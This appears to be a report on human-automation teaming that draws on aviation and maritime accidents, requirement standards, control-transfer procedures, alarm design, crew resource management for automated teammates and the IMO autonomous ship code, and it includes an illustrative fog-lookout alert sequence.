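There are three fair arguments for retraining crews without redesigning the equipment. Retraining is quick, while the TCAS correction took more than a decade to reach every aircraft. It suits failures in which the equipment worked and a simple action would have saved the crew. It also avoids the new hazards that a redesign can introduce, and a well-drilled crew can cope with faults that no designer foresaw.

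Written guidance did not prevent the Überlingen collision or the second 737 MAX crash. Pilots had guidance on conflicting orders from TCAS and controllers five years before the collision, and operators had Boeing's instructions on MCAS four months before the crash. In both cases, the crew had seconds or minutes to choose the right response while receiving contradictory signals.

The rarity of advisories makes this worse. At one per 6,567 hours, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would meet one about every nine years. Training would have to maintain a reflex for that long in pilots who are much more often following the controller's instructions. Airbus offers equipment as well as training. One function reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace, and another helps the crew fly the correct response through the autopilot or flight director. The second function addresses the weak responses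 that radar recorded most often, but it also gives pilots one more automatic function to monitor.

Retraining alone is reasonable as a temporary measure, or for a task crews perform often enough that supervisors can see whether the training worked. It is a poor permanent fix for a rare failure that leaves only seconds to respond, especially when changing the equipment would make the crew's first mistake survivable.

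## Interface, procedure and training rules for working with a digital crew member

Many of the rules that might have helped the crews in these accidents already exist, but they are spread across standards for spacecraft, aircraft, robots and ships. Standards usually set out what designers should do, but not whether doing so helps operators cope better with failures, so evidence of that has to come from other sources.

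In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from 14 sources and sorted them into six categories. They then tried the categories on a second collection of 448 requirements and could place 412 of them.

| Category | Number | Example, and where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | 56 | Notify the operator when a safety-critical function changes mode (NASA) |
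| Control and coordination | 59 | Indicate whether the human or the system should perform an operation at a given time (FAA) |
| Communication and decision support | 100 | Notify the operator when a problem is beyond a decision aid's capability (NASA) |
| Safety and risk mitigation | 61 | Take protective action, or ask the operator to take over, once the system passes a safety threshold (NASA) |
| Team performance monitoring | 9 | Monitor the human teammate's actions and performance (aviation research) |
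| Team capabilities and authority | 76 | Give users enough understanding of the automation to monitor it (FAA) |

All nine requirements in the monitoring category are about monitoring the human. Mavridou and colleagues found no requirements for monitoring the robot's performance in the first collection. Another 35 require the system to show its own status, but a system that has failed silently may report that it is healthy.

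Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, offers 165 questions for design teams, 51 of them shared with EASA's guidance. The questions include whether operators can check critical functions on displays that do not depend on the AI, whether they have seen the AI give wrong advice in a simulator, and whether they would have enough information to take over if the AI unexpectedly gave up control. A one-day session with the designers of a cockpit assistant produced 27 points for further work. The questions evidently help designers find gaps in a design, but the number of gaps found doesn't show that the finished product is safer.

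### Who has control, and in which mode

NASA's requirement to announce mode changes would not have been enough on the Manawanui, because the crew needed a reminder of the current mode. The mode display should therefore stay visible after the announcement ends. It would also help to show a message such as "Autopilot on: thruster controls have no effect" when someone moves a disconnected control, because an officer who has forgotten the mode has no reason to check the display but will be touching the controls.

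The IMO code for autonomous ships calls for a written plan that names the person or software performing each function, who supervises it, and where each of them is. The plan also has to describe how and when the ship changes from one mode of operation to another. This is useful preparation, but the bridge or control centre still has to display the current arrangement when somebody needs to know it.

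NASA's experiment with pilots at separate stations is the best test of such displays. The displays helped, but the experiment dealt with diverting to another airport, which is a different problem from mistaking the automation's mode.

Transfers of control need more than a display. An ISO robot standard quoted by Mavridou and colleagues lets autonomous operation resume after a detected failure only when somebody deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. Airlines teach a similar discipline for speech, in which a message counts as communicated only after the sender has transmitted it, the other person has received it and feedback has come back. Applied to a ship's steering, a confirmed transfer could go like this:

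1. The person giving up control selects the receiving station and states what is moving: steering, throttles or both.
2. The person at the receiving station accepts.
3. Both stations display who now has control of each.
4. The new helmsman makes a small rudder movement, and both people check that the rudder follows.

The last step protects against an incorrect display. The consent requirement needs an exception for emergencies, because a collapsed helmsman cannot agree to a transfer. The John S. McCain's backup mode provided such an exception, but the crew used it every day. A station should be able to take control without consent only if every other station then sounds an alert and displays the name of the station that took control.

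Some designs treat silence as consent. In a prototype that Kirwan evaluated, a tower assistant suggests changes to the order of landings and take-offs, and each change goes ahead if the controller does nothing. This saves a busy controller a keystroke, but a controller may also be silent because they are on the telephone or dealing with a problem with another aircraft. The default should therefore be whichever outcome is safer if the controller hasn't noticed the suggestion.

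### Warning early and falling back safely

The IMO code distinguishes the limits of one system from the operational envelope of the whole ship. Fog might take an electronic lookout outside its limits while the ship stays within its envelope, provided a person can take over. The code calls this a degraded state. Under the code, every autonomous or remotely operated system should be able to detect whether it is within its limits.

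A lookout that reported fog only when it reached its limit could meet that provision and still leave the crew no time to respond. The FAA guidance in Mavridou and colleagues' collection is more useful because it bases early warnings on how long the user needs to adjust. The IMO code specifies "ample time" but gives no figure. Response times measured in drivers are a poor guide for a ship whose officer may be asleep two decks below.

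If nobody takes over, the ship should enter its fallback state. Under the code, it should notify its crew and any remote operators when it enters that state and while it remains there. Depending on the risk, the ship may need several independent fallbacks. Designers should check this independence carefully, because one blinded camera can disable every fallback that relies on it. The Cruise taxi's attempt to pull over showed that the choice of fallback also matters.

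### Evidence that the system is healthy

Under NASA's standard, a system should show its present state and a projection of its future state, including how uncertain the projection is. The standard's example is battery power compared with the distance left to travel. This lets an operator anticipate a problem, but only if the readings are right. On the Royal Majesty, Loran-C was the useful check because it did not depend on the failed GPS antenna. An operator who suspects a silent failure needs at least one such independent source and a procedure for when to consult it.

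Kirwan reports that pilots and controllers using three prototype assistants noticed when the software was wrong, which was usually because of an error in its database. Nobody had taught them how to recognise such faults. This is encouraging, but they knew they were testing prototypes and so had good reason to check. If the software went a year without a mistake, the same people might check much less.

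### Ranking alarms

Designers should rank alarms by how soon the crew must respond. US rules for airliners reserve "warning" for a condition that needs an immediate response, and place cautions and advisories below it. Mavridou and colleagues quote the requirement that warnings and cautions attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. On ships, an "alarm" ranks above a "warning", so a control centre that recruits both pilots and mariners should teach them all the same set of terms.

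Urgent messages are worth presenting through two senses, but if every routine message has a sound, those sounds can hide the urgent ones, as the altitude alert may have done on Air France 447. Minor messages can appear silently on a screen. Several alarms with one cause should appear as one message that names the cause, with the other alarms listed underneath.

### How much of the machine's reasoning to show

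Saunders and colleagues tested an assistant for shutting down an engine that presented its actions in three ways. A screen showed completed checklist items in green, waiting items in amber and the current one in white, with a countdown. A voice narrated the actions. The throttle lever also moved by itself, so that the pilot could see and feel what the software was doing. Pilots complained about the voice, which suggests that more information can slow an operator even when it is correct.

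The prototypes in Kirwan's paper suggest that how much an assistant should explain depends on how much time the user has. One assistant uses physiological sensors to detect that a pilot is startled, compares where the pilot is looking with where they should be looking, and highlights the neglected instrument. It also summarises its assessment on a separate tablet, but pilots recovering from a loss of control did not use it. Another assistant proposes three alternative airports and lets pilots open a further layer of reasons, since they have minutes to decide. For the tower assistant, one line of explanation was usually enough. These findings are mostly users' reactions to prototypes, with about a dozen pilots in each cockpit trial, so they are better evidence of what people will read than of what makes them safer.

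Visible reasoning can also mislead, because the reasons that made people comply with a route planner could also make them follow a bad route. Some trials must therefore include wrong advice with a plausible explanation on the screen. If the advice is always right, the display that persuades people most will score best.

### Crew resource management with a machine

Crew resource management began after airline accidents around the 1970s in which the crew coordinated poorly even though the aircraft was working. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues propose extending it to software. According to their history of the subject, early courses borrowed assessments of personality and leadership style from business schools, and pilots did not much like them. Such assessments might predict performance, but they did not necessarily change behaviour,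 and airlines gradually moved to teaching specific actions that an instructor could watch and grade in a simulator. A course that only tells operators to have "appropriate trust" in their software would repeat the early courses' mistake of not teaching specific actions.

One of these actions is "verbalize, verify, monitor". A pilot states an intended change, such as a new autopilot mode. A colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch whether it happens. The pilot can also phrase the change as a question, in case they are the one who is confused. On a ship, an officer might ask "Turning to starboard, ship in hand?" before touching the controls, which would give the supervisor a reason to look at the mode. This habit is sensible, but the PARC/CAST group's observations of airline crews showed that it is not a complete defence.

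Shively and colleagues also describe threat and error management, which assumes that every crew will make mistakes. The crew tries to avoid known threats, repair errors early and, if both fail, recover to a safe state. A crew about to survey near a reef could agree in the briefing, while they have time to think, to suspect the autopilot first if the ship does not turn.

An emergency checklist for a control that does not respond could begin in the same way:

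1. Who or what has control? Check every station.
2. Which mode is it in?
3. Take control at one named station and tell everyone.
4. Make a small movement and see whether the ship or vehicle responds.
5. If it does not, follow the drill for an equipment failure.

These steps would have suited both naval ships, and they take only a few seconds if the equipment really has broken. They should not come first in an aircraft that is about to stall. The crew of Air France 447 needed to set a safe pitch and thrust before asking why the autopilot had disconnected.

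### Does the training work?

In the most direct test, a drone experiment by Johnson and colleagues, practice in communicating helped teams handle their digital pilot's failures, but warnings about its limits did not. The result is small, but it agrees with what airlines learned about teaching actions.

The case for practising unannounced failures is more indirect. It rests on cases such as Air France 447, whose co-pilots did not use a procedure they had recently practised, and on Parasuraman and colleagues' evidence that people become complacent when a system is consistently reliable. A crew caught out in a simulator will plausibly check more afterwards, but none of this evidence comes from a comparison of announced and unannounced practice.

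An airline or shipping company could make that comparison cheaply by telling half of its crews which failure to expect in their next simulator session, giving the other half no warning, and testing all of them on a different, unannounced failure six months later. The instructors would record how long each crew took to notice, what they thought had failed, and whether they checked who had control. They should also include sessions in which nothing fails, because crews who meet a failure in every session may learn to override software that is working properly.

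Employers also have to decide how to treat an operator whose reasonable choice turns out badly. Kirwan points out that operators may have to explain why they missed the fault in an AI's advice if they followed it, or why they rejected the advice if they did not. Either prospect discourages honest reports, including those that instructors most need for training.

### Remote control centres and the IMO code

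An operator ashore cannot feel a ship vibrate or hear its engine change pitch, so they rely more on the displays. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, set out to predict, before a control centre is built, the errors its design would cause. The thesis breaks an environmental survey by an uncrewed ship into small tasks and applies a method called SHERPA to each. The analyst asks how the operator might get the task wrong, what would follow, whether a later step would reveal the error, and how the design could prevent it.

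When selecting a ship to command, an operator responsible for three ships could send an order to the wrong one and discover this only when the intended ship failed to turn. The operator might by then suspect a breakdown, as happened on the Manawanui, but here an extra ship would be in danger. Putting the ship's name and position beside the "send" button would make the error less likely. The method is good at finding such problems early, but its predictions are judgements, and somebody should compare them with the errors operators actually make.

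Lynch also developed a list of observable behaviours for judging a human-machine team, including communication, backup and performance monitoring. The list has markers for the machine as well as the human, so an instructor could record that the software failed to acknowledge an order instead of marking down only the operator. After reviewing research on remote maritime teams, Josten calls for long-term studies that test such changes in real operations.

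The IMO's voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Cyprus Mail reports that the IMO expected to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to plan the experience-gathering period, then continue work on a mandatory version in 2028 and adopt it by July 2030.

For remote control centres, the IMO code asks for:

- a certificate for each ship that the centre operates, with surveys that test whether ship and centre work together
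- a document setting the minimum staff for each ship, and an approved plan for sharing watches if there are several
- a fresh look at the original approval when circumstances change, for example when a centre approved for one ship adds a second
- further surveys after major changes, including software updates that may affect compatibility or stability
- operators who can interpret the system's outputs, supervise it and override it.

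In principle, the provisions on staffing and added ships address the kind of backlog Waymo had in San Francisco. The provision on updates is also valuable because a software update introduced the weakness in the Airbus A320's computers. The provisions also say that crew and remote operators should always be "able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions, which is harder to achieve. Bainbridge argues that people who only watch become less able and less prepared, so a company will need to show how its operators keep in practice.

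The code applies to cargo ships and excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service, so it would not have covered the Royal Majesty, the John S. McCain or the Manawanui even if it had existed at the time.

### Messages from an electronic lookout as fog thickens

Suppose a cargo ship is crossing open water at night with an electronic lookout on watch and nobody on the bridge, an arrangement Tervo thinks may one day be acceptable. The system needs visibility of at least 2 nautical miles. The officer on call needs 2 minutes to wake and acknowledge a message, 5 to reach the bridge and 8 to take in the traffic. A 5-minute margin brings the total to 20 minutes. These figures are invented.

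The system should call the officer when:

visibility ≤ limit + (rate of fall × time the officer needs)

If visibility is falling by 1 mile every 10 minutes, it will fall by 2 miles in the 20 minutes the officer needs, so the call should go out at 4 miles. If the fog is thickening twice as fast, the call should go out at 6 miles. A fixed threshold of 4 miles would then give the officer only 10 minutes.

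| Time | Visibility | Message | Rank and delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 6 miles | "Lookout working. Visibility 6 miles. Limit 2 miles." | Status; screen only |
| 02:10 | 5 miles | "Visibility falling 1 mile every 10 minutes. Limit expected 02:40." | Caution; screen only |
| 02:20 | 4 miles | "Human lookout needed by 02:40. Fog: all cameras affected. Acknowledge." | Warning; sound and light on the bridge and in the officer's cabin |
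| 02:22 | 3.8 miles | "No reply from officer. Master needed on bridge by 02:40." | Warning; sent to the master, only if the officer has not replied |
| 02:35 | 2.5 miles | "Three vessels tracked, nearest 2 miles on port bow. Sound signals not monitored. Accept lookout?" | Handover; bridge screen |
| After acceptance | | "Officer has the lookout. Cameras assisting only." | Status; bridge screen and master's display |
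| 02:40 | 2 miles | "No human lookout. Ship slowing to 5 knots." | Alarm; throughout the crew's quarters, only if nobody has accepted |

If the officer doesn't answer, the master is called at 02:22 and should be ready by 02:37, with 3 minutes to spare. Waiting 10 minutes before calling would make the master too late.

The words "all cameras affected" let the officer check the diagnosis, because fog should affect every camera and salt on a lens only one. The officer can also look for a vessel that radar shows 3 miles away. If its lights are clearly visible, the lookout's estimate of visibility is probably wrong.

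The handover message mentions sound because ships in fog signal their presence with horns. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) reports that a February draft of the code calls for navigation systems to monitor all information necessary for safe navigation but sets no specific standard for evaluating sound signals or radio calls. Most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate these. An officer who took "lookout working" to include listening would be relying on the system to listen when nobody was listening. Once the officer has the lookout, the system should not read its messages aloud, because the officer has to listen for other ships.

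A ship can also run straight into a fog bank, leaving no useful rate of falling visibility to measure. The limit alarm and the fallback then have to come at once. If an officer still needs 15 minutes to get ready, the ship will cover 1.25 miles in that time at 5 knots, compared with 3.75 miles at 15 knots. Slowing down gives only partial protection, because a large ship takes time to lose speed and other vessels keep moving.

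When the fog lifts, the system should offer to resume the lookout only after visibility has stayed above 5 miles for some time, and should wait for the officer to agree. Otherwise, in patchy fog, the lookout could switch back and forth between the officer and the system all night. The company could test the whole sequence by simulating falling visibility without telling the officers, and counting how many were ready before visibility reached 2 miles.
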